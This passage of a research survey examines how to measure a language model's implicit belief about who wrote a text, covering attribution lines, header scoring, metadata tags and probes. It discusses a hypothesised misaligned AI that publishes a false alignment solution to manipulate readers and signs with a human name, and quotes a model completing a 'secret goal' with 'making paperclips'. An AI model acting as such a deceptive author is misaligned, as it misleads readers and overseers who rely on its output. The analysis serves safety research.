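# Measuring a predictive model's implicit belief about who authored a text

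## What does it mean for a predictor to have a belief about an author?

A language model is a program, today a neural network, that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow a given text. It generates text by picking a token, appending it and repeating the process. Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they produce a base model by feeding it the openings of documents, such as news articles, code and forum threads, and adjusting its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In post-training, they adjust it further, using example dialogues, human preferences or other rewards, so that it acts as an assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) liken a base model to an author who must model the psychology of the characters in a story, which include real and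 fictional AI systems.

What comes next in a document depends a good deal on who wrote it. A virologist and a satirist would continue a paragraph on vaccines differently, and a model has only the paragraph to work from. Predicting well therefore involves, in effect, a guess about the author. Some AI safety researchers worry about that guess because a growing share of authors are machines. A request for work better than people produce might lead a model to predict text from a machine author, and its output might then take on that machine's habits, including bad ones. Testing whether this happens requires a way to measure the model's estimate of who the author is, which the model never has to state.

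Calling a model a predictor means treating it as something that estimates which text would come next and has no aims of its own. It has a belief about the author only in a limited sense: the probability it implicitly gives to each kind of author, such as a human, an AI, or a particular person.

### The prompt as evidence

The usual way to write this down treats the author as a hidden variable:

P(text | prompt) = sum over authors of P(author | prompt) × P(text | author, prompt)

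The probability that a model gives a continuation, P(text | prompt), is an average of the probabilities that each candidate author would continue this way, P(text | author, prompt), weighted by the author belief, P(author | prompt). Only P(text | prompt) is directly available from the model. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can compute it by multiplying them along the text. By Bayes' rule, the author belief is proportional to how common such authors are, P(author), times how likely they were to write the prompt, P(prompt | author).

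Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of authors are AIs, that every author writes one text, and that 30% of AI texts but 5% of human texts are flawless. Of 1,000 texts, 100 come from AIs, 30 of them flawless, and 900 come from people, 45 of them flawless. So 30 of the 75 flawless texts, or 40%, come from AIs. Flawlessness is six times as common among AI texts, so it raises the odds of AI authorship from 1:9 to 6:9. Researchers often prefer log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because they can then add up the evidence. Here the initial log-odds of −2.20 plus 1.79 for flawlessness gives −0.41, measured in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm.

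The predictor's belief about the author then affects how it predicts the continuation. Suppose further that one AI author in five and one human author in a hundred include a covert advertisement in the next page, regardless of the quality of the page before. Without any evidence about the author, a good predictor gives an advertisement a probability of 2.9%. After a flawless first page, it raises that probability to 8.6%, although nothing in the prompt concerned advertising.

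*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the same equation, with "concept" in place of "author", to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues treat the examples as evidence about what kind of document this is. They proved that if a model fits its training distribution exactly and the concepts differ enough, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. By analogy, a predictor reading a long text by one author should quickly become confident about who wrote it, since every page multiplies the odds again.

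The formula is an identity of probability theory, so it does not show that a network computes the sum. The left side does not even determine the terms on the right, since a model that predicts bland prose may be predicting a bland human author or a bland machine. Evidence of the model's belief about the author has to come from elsewhere, such as a byline it completes or its internal state.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a toy case in which a predictor learns to represent a text's author. He imagined an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 documents of ten propositions each, without author labels, and trained a small recurrent network to predict them. He then trained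 a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input, to identify the author type. Using the activations at the fifth token, the probe was right on 98% of new documents. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, 89% of what it generated was A-type, so the network's representation of the author also shaped the text it produced.

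The three author types are much simpler than the range of authors on the internet, and Andreas grants that real models do not infer their authors so cleanly. His distinction between representing an author and using that representation still applies to real models, as does his caution about the word "belief". A model trained on people who contradict one another need not have its own view on whether a given proposition is true; such views belong to the authors it imitates. A belief about the author is different, because the predictor needs it to determine which author to imitate.

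### Which author, and which quality

"Who does the model think is writing?" can refer to the author of a text already given, such as an essay in the prompt, or to the author of the text about to be produced. These differ in an ordinary chat, where a person wrote the question and a post-trained model has learned that an AI assistant writes the reply. The question can also be whether the model recognizes itself as the author. A model could be good at telling machine prose from human prose and still be unable to tell its own prose from another model's. The feared shift concerns the author of the coming text, but most of the convenient tests concern a text that somebody has already written.

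A prompt can also convey quality in more than one way. Displayed quality is how good the text already in the prompt is. Requested quality is how good the prompt says the coming text is or should be. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give an example of requested quality in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a study of how one might use a powerful predictor safely. They gave text-davinci-003, a post-trained OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), and the model wrote that there is no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, naming a research group in the field, the model wrote an introduction that announced a full solution.

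Hubinger and colleagues stress that a prompt can only supply observations, never facts about the world. A heading that promises a better solution is evidence only that the document claims to contain one. In the invented example, seeing a flawless text multiplies the odds of an AI author by six. A label that promises flawlessness multiplies the odds only by the ratio of how often AI texts and human texts carry such labels, and people also praise their own work. If that ratio is one, the belief stays at 10%, however extravagant the label. An experiment that varies the request may therefore give different results from one that varies the sample shown, so neither can replace the other.

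### The argument for worry

Hubinger and colleagues start from the assumption that a model really is a predictor and reason as follows.

1. AIs write a growing share of the internet, so a growing share of training text is theirs. This raises the base rate of AI authorship for any text.
2. As AI systems improve, excellence becomes stronger evidence of an AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 pointed to exceptional human players. By 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine.
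3. Some requests go beyond what people are at all likely to produce, such as a full solution to the alignment problem within a year. The human hypothesis then has so little probability left that explanations which were remote before can overtake it.
4. One such explanation is a misaligned AI, that is, one whose aims conflict with people's, which publishes a false solution in order to manipulate its readers. A predictor that settled on this explanation would write its best guess at what such an AI would publish.
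5. The guess could do damage even if the predictor itself were far from superhuman. A human researcher who did his honest best to act as a malign superintelligence would be a bad person to take advice from.

A model can attribute a text to a malign superintelligence even if its training data contains nothing written by one. The model only has to give some probability to such a superintelligence existing. When a request is for something less likely than that, a malign author becomes a plausible explanation for the text. One remedy they consider is therefore to limit requests to what a human would plausibly write.

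Given a predictor, the first two steps are little more than arithmetic. The argument could fail at the third, which requires the AI hypothesis to explain a strange prompt better than any other hypothesis does. Hubinger and colleagues describe several rivals. The document may be fiction or an April Fools' post. The prompt may look like something a person wrote to extract an answer from a model. Or the text may just fall short of its title, as it did when text-davinci-003 continued the plain heading, so a request for superhuman work could well produce a prediction of disappointing human work.

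The fourth step requires a separate estimate, the probability that an author is misaligned given that it is an AI. Models have certainly learned to produce such characters. Marks and colleagues report that when someone began the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic assistant, with a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example of a misaligned goal. But the opening words had already implied a secret goal, so the completion is evidence about which AI characters the model can produce, and it leaves open whether a demand for quality would elicit a misaligned one. After post-training, the expected author of an assistant's reply is an AI from the start, so the shift to look for would be from one kind of AI to another.

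### One transcript

Hubinger and colleagues begin this argument with a single sample as evidence. They gave text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, the heading "The future of AI" and set the temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most probable token. The model produced five bland paragraphs on jobs, misuse and the importance of staying informed. To see which author the model would name, they had it complete a last line that began "This article was written by", and it added "an AI writer". They inferred that by the end of the sample the model assigned most of its probability to an AI author, and they called this very concerning.

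They say the sample was their first attempt, not one picked from many. They add in a footnote that they got the same output again that day. When they later tried the same prompt at the same setting, they got a different output and suspected that the model had changed in the meantime. If it had, nobody can rerun the original experiment.

Text-davinci-002 was not a pure predictor either. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in another footnote that reinforcement learning may have biased the model toward calling itself an AI. The concern is sound, but OpenAI had trained this model by supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, using demonstrations by people and samples from earlier models that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Part of the text it had most recently learned to predict therefore came from AI systems, so "an AI writer" may have been a fair guess because of the fine-tuning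 data rather than the internet at large. The base model davinci would have avoided this problem, but at temperature zero it mostly repeated itself or reproduced memorized passages.

Even a pure predictor's sample would not support the inference about probability mass. At temperature zero, the program selects the most probable token at each step, and the output doesn't show how much more probable that token was than the alternatives. Suppose that after "written by" the word "an" had a probability of 15% and no human first name had more than 2%. The program would select "an" and probably continue with "AI", even though human names together might hold most of the remaining 85%, divided among thousands of names.

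The position of the line matters as well. When the same researchers put "This article was written by" directly under the heading, before any article, the model filled in "Sophia". They offer two explanations for the difference. The model may have updated on its own machine-like paragraphs, or a closing line of that form may be something that occurs mainly in AI texts, so that the words themselves gave the answer away. ("Sophia" is not conclusive either, being also the name of a well-known humanoid robot.)

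Most importantly, the prompt didn't ask for a good article, and the article is poor. It was about AI, a subject on which the researchers themselves believed the model had seen machine-written articles in particular. The transcript shows that one post-trained model, on one day, named an AI when researchers asked who had written an article about AI that the model itself had generated. This is relevant to the first step of the argument but barely to the later ones.

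### From anecdote to measurement

Hubinger and colleagues knew that the matter needed experiments, and their list of open problems contains several:

- Give a model an expert demonstration and an amateur demonstration of the same task, and record how often it attributes each to an AI or to a human. Then check whether the answers follow how good AIs and humans actually are at that task.
- Tell the model that something very advanced now exists, such as molecular nanotechnology, and see whether it credits people or AIs.
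- Test how well models distinguish AI text from human text, and whether this changes when the AI in question is the model itself.
- Measure how chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, changes the log-probability of "this was written by an AI" against that of a human author.

They also suggest reading the belief from metadata tags, for models that saw such tags in training.

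The expert-and-amateur comparison is much more informative when checked against AIs' actual skill at each task. A predictor of the kind the argument assumes should lean toward an AI author for expert chess and a human author for expert bricklaying. A model that leans toward an AI author for anything polished also has a belief about the author, but a cruder one, closer to a stereotype about machine prose. The chain-of-thought experiment has a different problem, because the model writes the reasoning, which then becomes new evidence in the prompt of a machine author, whatever the task.

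One source of criteria for judging these measures is *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), which addresses the related question of when an internal representation of truth should count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein ask that the representation be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent under rewording and logical combination, uniform across subjects, and used, meaning that it helps determine the output. Each criterion can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The coherence criterion grew out of a failure of earlier truth probes, which had scored above 80% on common facts but fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in the original data but not elsewhere.

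A measure of a model's belief about authorship must first track that belief. It should give the same result for "an AI wrote this" and "no human wrote this", in both essays and code. The probability of an AI byline can differ from the probability of an AI author, because authors may not label themselves honestly. If a model assigns a 40% probability to an AI author, a 50% chance that an AI author would identify itself as one, and no chance that a human would claim to be an AI, then it assigns 20% to an AI byline. Accuracy is harder to ensure here than for facts about the world, because text that has not been written has no author to check the answer against. Researchers can calibrate a measure on texts of known origin, but they must then assume that the calibration holds for unwritten texts.

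A measure should also avoid creating the belief it is meant to detect. A question about AI authorship becomes part of the prompt, so the predictor uses it as evidence. The closing byline in the transcript may be an example of this. One defence is to ask the same question after two prompts that differ only in quality and compare the log-odds. The question's effect cancels out if it shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both cases.

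Finally, the measured belief has to affect how the model continues the text. Andreas could show this in his toy network by setting the internal state and watching the text change. If a model's answer changes from "human" to "AI" but its continuation stays the same, the researcher has learned how the model answers questions about authors, but the danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe is in the continuation.

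## Can the belief be read from an attribution line or a metadata tag?

The method closest to plain prediction is to have the model complete an attribution line. A researcher adds a line such as "Author:" or "Written by" to a text and reads off the probabilities the model assigns to the next word. Hubinger and colleagues sampled only one completion of such a line, so they could not see how close the alternatives were in probability.

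### The attribution line

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the answer strings. "An AI", "a language model" and "ChatGPT" might count as AI, and "a human" and "a person" as human.
2. Add up the spellings. "AI", "A.I." and "an AI" are separate strings whose probabilities belong together. Each string has to include whatever ends the line, such as a full stop, because "an AI" is also the beginning of "an AI researcher", who is a person.
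3. Record how much probability falls on all the chosen answers together. If the total is tiny, the measurement concerns a rare kind of byline.
4. Repeat with other wordings and, where the line offers options, with the options in both orders.
5. Take the log-odds, log P(AI) − log P(human), and compare them between prompts.

Suppose that after a plain essay, the AI strings have a total probability of 0.02 and the human strings 0.06. After a polished essay, both have 0.03. The log-odds rise from −1.10 to 0, a shift of 1.10 nats, which triples the odds that the author is an AI. P(AI) rises by only 50%. The rest of the shift comes from the fall in P(human), which a researcher who tracked only the AI strings would miss.

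In both cases, over 90% of the probability went to neither set of strings. Much of it presumably went to people's names, since people usually sign essays with those. Suppose names had a total probability of 0.50 in both cases. If the researcher counts them as human, the odds go from 0.02 : 0.56 to 0.03 : 0.53, and the shift shrinks to 0.46 nats, or a factor of about 1.6. The first calculation compares only authors who describe themselves by kind, while the one that includes names comes closer to measuring the author belief as a whole. Including names takes more work, because no list of names is complete and some names are ambiguous ("Claude" could be a person or an AI). A practical substitute is to sample several hundred completions and sort them.

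Another way to deal with the missing probability is a forced choice: "The author of this text, a human or an AI, was". This moves most of the probability onto two answers. But it also hints to the model that AI authorship is in question, and models may favour an option because of its position. Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes a constant preference for the first or second position, but it doesn't remove the effect of the hint.

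### Base models that name an author

There is informal evidence that base models can identify individual authors, which is much harder than telling humans from AIs. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, pasted a new comment of his own into the base model of GPT-4, added a date and the word "Author:", and the model completed the line with his name. The blogger dynomight gave ten chat models a post that was not yet public and asked who had written it. Two correctly named dynomight, and five named Scott Alexander, a better-known blogger. A reader then gave the post to the base model Llama 3.1 405B with "Author:" at the end, and the model continued with "dynomiiiiiiiiiight".

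Dynomight explained that the blog once had a subscription form that spelled the name with the same surplus letters. The model may therefore have learned that posts in this style tend to have this string near the end. A researcher who had counted only the correct spelling would have recorded a failure, even though the answer was right as a prediction of the web page, which is all the method measures.

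These trials show that an attribution line can bring out author information in a base model. They give little evidence of how often it does, since they involve a few samples of text by writers who have published a great deal online. The model may also have identified the writers from their subject matter. *Truesight*, a proposal for a then unbuilt benchmark, lists the missing controls: masking names and places, paraphrasing the text to remove its style, and recruiting private authors whose writing was never in the training data.

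The proposal also uses forced choice and log-probabilities instead of free answers. A post-trained model may decline to guess at a stranger's background because it has learned that doing so is rude, and its refusal doesn't show what it could infer. Probabilities over fixed options avoid the refusal, and *Truesight* treats them as a reasonable approximation to what the model believes. That seems right for a base model but less certain for a post-trained one, because post-training changes the probabilities themselves. If training has made "I can't tell" more likely, it may also have changed the relative probabilities of the other answers.

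### Scoring the text under two headers

The attribution line can also go first. A researcher puts "Written by an AI" above a text and adds up the log-probabilities of the text's tokens, then does the same under "Written by a human". The difference is the log-likelihood ratio, the weight of the text as evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the author belief:

log-odds after the text = log-odds before the text + log P(text | AI header) − log P(text | human header)

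Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) used an early form of this method with *CTRL*, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters. They trained it on 140 GB of text and began every training sequence with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg or a particular Reddit forum. The codes were mainly meant to control what the model generated, but the researchers also used them to infer a sentence's likely source, by scoring the sentence under every code and ranking the sources. The top-ranked source was Gutenberg for the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet and a legal advice forum for "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent."

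The ranking was sensitive to small changes in the text. For "Global warming is a lie." the top sources were forums for unpopular opinions and conspiracy theories. Without the full stop, the top source was a forum for simple explanations, and the conspiracy forum was no longer in the top three. Keskar and colleagues note this sensitivity and warn that the scores measure only how much each code influences a sequence.

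They also gave every source the same prior probability, because the actual shares of the training data favoured large sources too heavily. This is sensible for finding the source that best explains a sentence, but it discards the part of the belief that reflects how common each source is. The argument for worry starts from the growing share of AI text, which a uniform prior would ignore. To include that share, a researcher has to estimate the prior separately, for example from an attribution line with no text above it.

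Every sequence in CTRL's training began with a code for its source, so the model learned the probability of a text given its source. Ordinary base models aren't trained this way, and they process "Written by an AI" like any other sentence. That sentence probably occurs most often above samples presented as examples of AI writing, so an essay may score badly under it because it doesn't resemble those samples.

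A further problem is that small differences per token add up over a long text. Suppose that the AI header raises the log-probability of each token of an essay by 0.02 nats on average, which makes each token about 2% more probable. Over 500 tokens this adds up to 10 nats, which multiplies the odds of an AI author by about 22,000. Even starting odds of 1 to 9 would become about 2,400 to 1 in favour of an AI.

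Such confidence would be correct if every token contributed fresh evidence of that size, but a small error repeated 500 times has the same effect. If the header merely makes technical words slightly more likely, every technical word in an essay on computing counts again as evidence of a machine. The raw log-odds of a long text are therefore a better guide to the direction of the evidence than to its strength, and a consistent bias can make even the direction wrong. Researchers can reduce these errors by comparing texts of equal length and subject, and by checking the scores on texts whose authors they know. Dividing the log-odds by the number of tokens gives a less extreme figure, but the result can no longer be interpreted as log-odds.

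### When the two methods disagree

Bayes' rule implies that the two methods should agree in a coherent model. If a text is 2 nats more probable under the AI header, then reading it should raise the model's log-odds of an AI byline by 2 nats.

The way a network computes probabilities doesn't guarantee this agreement. A text with a header and the same text with a byline are different strings, and the model learned to predict each from documents that resembled it. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured how closely base models follow Bayes' rule. In one of their items, the model completes "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. They recorded how much the odds between the two names changed when the statement "I prefer reading social observers" came first. Then they reversed the order and recorded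 how much more probable the statement was after one name than after the other. For a coherent model, the two measurements would be equal in nats.

They ran 6,460 such comparisons on each model, in five model families. The table gives the largest model they report for each family.

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
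| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

The correlation shows that the two numbers rise and fall together. The slope measures how far the odds moved for each nat that the reversed order implied. It would be 1 in a coherent model and was below 0.5 in all of these, so the models updated less than half as much as they should have. The two numbers had opposite signs in about a quarter of cases, though some of those cases may have had hardly any evidence either way.

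Agreement improved with model size, and today's frontier models are far larger than any in the table. But Imran and colleagues caution against extrapolating, and their items concerned topics such as favourite novelists, not who wrote a text. They also found that models under-updated more when the evidence was less probable. Any particular 500-token essay is vastly less probable than a short remark about social observers, so if the pattern holds at that length, results from headers and bylines will differ more for essays than they did in this experiment.

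The header and byline methods can disagree for two reasons. The model may have no single belief about the author for both methods to reveal. Or the header and the byline may mean different things, because documents that open with "Written by an AI" differ from documents that close with it, in which case a coherent predictor should give different answers. Varying the wording helps to separate these explanations, because a gap that disappears under another phrasing probably came from the original phrase.

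A likelihood that doesn't depend on the model under study also helps. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the measure of Imran and colleagues to games between language models, and takes the likelihoods from the opponent's action probabilities. For text by a known AI, a researcher could likewise use the probability that AI assigned to each token. No such probabilities are available for human authors, so the human half of the ratio would still be an estimate.

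### Metadata tags

Most of these difficulties arise because a byline is ordinary text, which authors can include, omit or phrase as they like. Hubinger and colleagues describe an alternative, which they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. The developer inserts tags at random points in the training text, each giving the document's URL and date in random order. The model learns to predict the contents of the tags like any other tokens. Afterwards, anyone can insert the tag's opening marker at any point in a text and read the model's belief about the text's source and date from the tokens it predicts next.

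A byline at the end of an article may itself suggest an AI author, as it may have with text-davinci-002. If the developer places tags at random, a tag's position carries no information about the document, so a researcher could query the model after every paragraph and watch the belief change without influencing it. Because the fields are also in random order, the researcher can fill in one and read the model's prediction for the other.

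The proposal covers source and date. To measure the model's belief about the author directly, the tag would also need a field for the kind of author, which the developer would have to know. A quality field would be useful too, because the researcher could set it to different values before any text and see how the model's prediction for the author field changes.

Several groups have since trained models with metadata, nearly always to make training more efficient, and most put the metadata before the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a recipe in which each document follows its URL for the first 90% of training, and the last 10% has no metadata, so that the finished model works without it. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with URLs needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. *Step 3.5 Flash*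 (2026) describes a large model trained with metadata before the text throughout the phase it covers, but after about 3.8 trillion tokens the developers stopped training the model to predict the metadata.

Models of this kind suit the header method because, like CTRL, they have learned how text depends on its label. They are poorly suited to the query that McDonell and Reynolds had in mind, because a model that always sees the label first never has to infer it from the text. Training this way may even weaken the model's ability to do so. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial grammars, models trained with metadata were worse than models trained without it at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but did as well with longer prompts.

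Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the query itself in *Beyond URLs*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages, and in some runs they put the metadata after the text and trained the model to predict it. One kind of metadata was a two-digit quality score. When they gave the trained model a text followed by the marker that opens the metadata, it produced a score, and they describe its predictions as highly accurate. The training did little harm, as the model averaged 46.8 on nine benchmarks, against 46.7 for a model trained without metadata. However, its internal states carried less information about a text's topic than those of a model trained on coarser scores, and Fan and colleagues suspect that it had specialised too much in predicting scores.

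So a model can learn to report a hidden property of a text when someone opens a tag. But this model learned to report the output of an automatic scorer, which imitated another language model's ratings. If a detection program supplied the tags for AI authorship, the model would likewise learn to predict the program's output, including its mistakes.

The experiment also had its tags only at the end of each sequence, and their position may matter. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) used invented biographies to train models to cite the training document a fact came from. They placed each document's identifier at the beginning, at the end or after every sentence. With the identifier only at the end, the models failed to cite documents outside the set used as examples of citing. Such a model has learned to produce an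 identifier after a whole document, but the test gives it only a question and an answer about one fact. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this problem by training the model to recite the rest of the document first. That would spoil a measurement of author belief, because the model would add its own text before answering.

Citing a document is a different task from recognising a kind of author, but the result supports placing tags in many positions, as McDonell and Reynolds proposed. None of these experiments placed a field for human or AI authorship at random positions.

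### Undisclosed authors

The main objection to all these methods is that a byline may not name the real author. A predictor that has learned how often people put their own names on AI text may assign a probability near 1 to an AI having written an essay and still predict a human byline.

For the attribution line, the size of the error is easy to write down. Let d(AI) be the share of AI texts that carry an AI byline and d(human) the share of human texts that carry a human one, and assume that nobody signs falsely as the other kind. Then:

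log-odds of the byline = log-odds of the author + log(d(AI) / d(human))

The last term could be large, but if it is the same for two prompts, it cancels when they are compared, and the shift in the byline equals the shift in the author belief. This is the best reply to the objection and a good reason to report shifts instead of levels.

The reply fails if disclosure depends on quality, which it may well do. People might be more inclined to pass off an AI's essay as their own when it is good. Suppose that polish doubles the odds of an AI author but halves the share of AI texts that carry an AI byline. The byline's log-odds then don't change, and the experiment shows no effect. The experiment could also overstate the effect, if people mostly disclose AI authorship when the text is impressive. A researcher would need to know how disclosure varies with polish, or at least what relationship between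 them the model has learned.

False signatures break the assumption behind the formula, and they also affect the header method. In the earlier invented example, 30% of AI texts and 5% of human texts were flawless, a ratio of six. Suppose AIs wrote a fifth of the texts signed with human names. Then 10% of those texts are flawless, and the ratio falls to three. A predictor that had learned these frequencies perfectly would show a shift of 1.10 nats, but the true evidence is 1.79 nats.

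Another possible reply is to change the line to "The investigation concluded that the author was". Documents containing this line report who really wrote something, so the author's willingness to disclose matters less. But investigations are more common where somebody already suspects a machine, so the wording would raise the probability the model gives to a machine author. It could also change how much the text's polish affects that probability, since such investigations are often about suspiciously good essays.

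Metadata from the developer would be the most thorough remedy, because it doesn't have to depend on what the author chose to disclose. The developer could train a model on texts of known origin and label each one correctly, but doesn't know who wrote most of the text on the internet. Hubinger and colleagues note that even metadata is only an observation, which someone could fake or mislabel. They advise developers to use only genuine metadata in training and to make it as obvious as possible to the model that the metadata is genuine.

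Without such labels, bylines are better evidence that the model believes an AI wrote the text than that it believes a human did. As long as people don't sign as machines, the probability of an AI author is at least as high as the probability of an AI byline. But an AI can sign with a human name, so a low probability of an AI byline is compatible with almost any belief about the author. The two probabilities differ most for a manipulative AI, the central case in the argument for worry, because it would have strong reason to use a human name.

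## Why can a model represent authorship and still answer wrongly?

A model that mistakes an AI's text for a person's may not represent the difference between the two, or it may represent the difference but fail to use it in its answer. A researcher can't determine which happened from the answer alone. A probe can help because it uses the model's internal activations instead of its answer, as it did in Andreas's toy network.

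### How to train a probe

A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called the token's internal state. This state can draw on all earlier tokens but not later ones, so the last token's state can carry information about the whole text.

1. Run texts of known origin through the model and record the state at a chosen layer and token.
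2. Fit a linear classifier to these states. It learns one weight for each number in the list, and the weighted sum is the text's score, with higher scores meaning AI.
3. Test the classifier on texts from sources it has not seen. If the AI texts are rewrites of human ones, an original and its rewrites have to stay on the same side of the split, or the probe can profit from recognising the topic.
4. Shuffle the labels and repeat. Performance should now fall to chance.
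5. Train the same kind of classifier on the texts' word frequencies, without the model. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's success is no evidence that the model has worked out anything about authors beyond the words on the page.

The weights also define a direction in the space of possible states. Moving a state along this direction raises its AI score.

Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, used a method of this kind with Llama 3 8B. At every layer, they took the state at the text's last token, compressed its 4,096 numbers to 100, and trained a separate probe. On four benchmarks, the average of the probes' scores matched or beat all 16 existing detectors they tried. Between 10 and 100 labelled texts were enough for nearly full performance. They suggest that this simple method works because the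 states for AI texts occupy a narrower region of the space than those for human texts.

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the model, but not that the model uses it. The researcher supplied the labels, so the probe has learned which differences between texts go with the word "AI", and the model may never have learned that. A probe could probably also detect whether a text has many commas, but that would hardly show that the model has a belief about commas. A failed probe is inconclusive too, since the model may hold the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

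### Sensitivity and bias

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the same models' answers on three collections of German texts:

- 300 chat messages, cut to 25 words each. Students wrote 61 of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the other 239 on the same topics, with instructions to sound like someone in a private group chat.
- 103 segments of newspaper articles, 38 by a local journalist and 65 by GPT-5.4, which worked from the topics and facts of the journalist's articles.
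- 238 summaries of textbook chapters, half of them from the textbooks and half by ChatGPT 5.3.

Nobody had published the students' messages, and the newspaper articles had apparently never been available in digital form, so the models are unlikely to have memorised either.

Laubrock tested six open-weight base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) and their post-trained versions. He asked each one, in German, whether a human had written a text or an AI had generated it. He computed log P(AI) − log P(human) for the next word, averaged over both orders of the two options, instead of letting the model write an answer.

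To score these log-odds he used sensitivity, or d', a measure from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how well a judge separates two kinds of stimulus. Take every possible pair of one AI text and one human text, and count the share of pairs in which the AI text has the higher log-odds. This share is called the AUC. Then

d' = √2 × z(AUC)

where z converts a share into standard deviations of the normal distribution. If the AI text comes out ahead in 50% of pairs, d' is 0. An AUC of 76% gives a d' of 1, and 24% gives −1.

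Because d' depends only on how the texts rank, a general bias against answering "AI" can't lower it. For example, if a model gives an AI text log-odds of −3 for "AI" and a human text −2, it calls both human. Adding 2.5 nats to every text's log-odds to offset the bias moves the AI text to −0.5 and the human text to +0.5, so the model gets both wrong. Adding a constant can't change their order. A d' reliably below zero therefore means that something about AI texts shifts the answer toward "human", or something about human texts shifts it toward "AI".

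Bias was severe in this experiment. In 23 of 36 conditions with the plain prompt, a model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. The OLMo 2 base model labeled 89% of the chat messages AI with the options in one order and none of them with the order reversed. Accuracy would have revealed little about such models. The log-odds still varied from text to text, and d' measures whether they varied in the right direction.

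### Good probes, poor answers

The probes did well in every model. Two thirds of the way up the network, their median d' was 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries, which is close to the maximum measurable with 238 texts. With shuffled labels, the average AUC was 50%. The table gives the d' of the models' answers to the same plain prompt, before and after post-training.

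| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |
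| Median of the probes | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

Only the Gemma 3 12B base model came near its probe, and only on the summaries. Thirteen of the 18 d' values after post-training are below zero, although several are close enough to zero to amount to chance. The most extreme was −1.30, for the post-trained Qwen3 on newspaper segments in its own chat format. At that value, the model rates the human text as more AI-like than the AI text in about 82% of pairs.

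Post-training lowered d' in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average change across model families was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). The rise for OLMo 3 on the summaries is doubtful, because that model put only about 30% of its probability on the two answer words. With two more versions of the prompt included, the average change was −0.29. This average is more reliable than the individual comparisons, since only 8 of the 18 showed a fall with all three prompts. In the three models with published checkpoints from intermediate stages of post-training, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers.

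This is a problem for measuring author belief by asking the model. A base model is closer to a pure predictor, but most of the base models answered with near-chance accuracy. The post-trained models answered more decisively and, on average, less accurately.

Laubrock also tested whether the models merely had the wrong idea of what AI text looks like. If so, labelled examples in the prompt should help. Two examples did almost nothing, but sixteen reliably raised d' in 8 of 11 cases on the chat messages and in 4 of 6 on the summaries. Post-trained models still did worse than their base models. On the chat messages, Gemma 3 4B reached a d' of 0.48 before post-training and −0.27 after it. A wrong idea of AI text therefore explains part of the failure, but not the part that post-training added.

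### Word frequencies and the problem of genre

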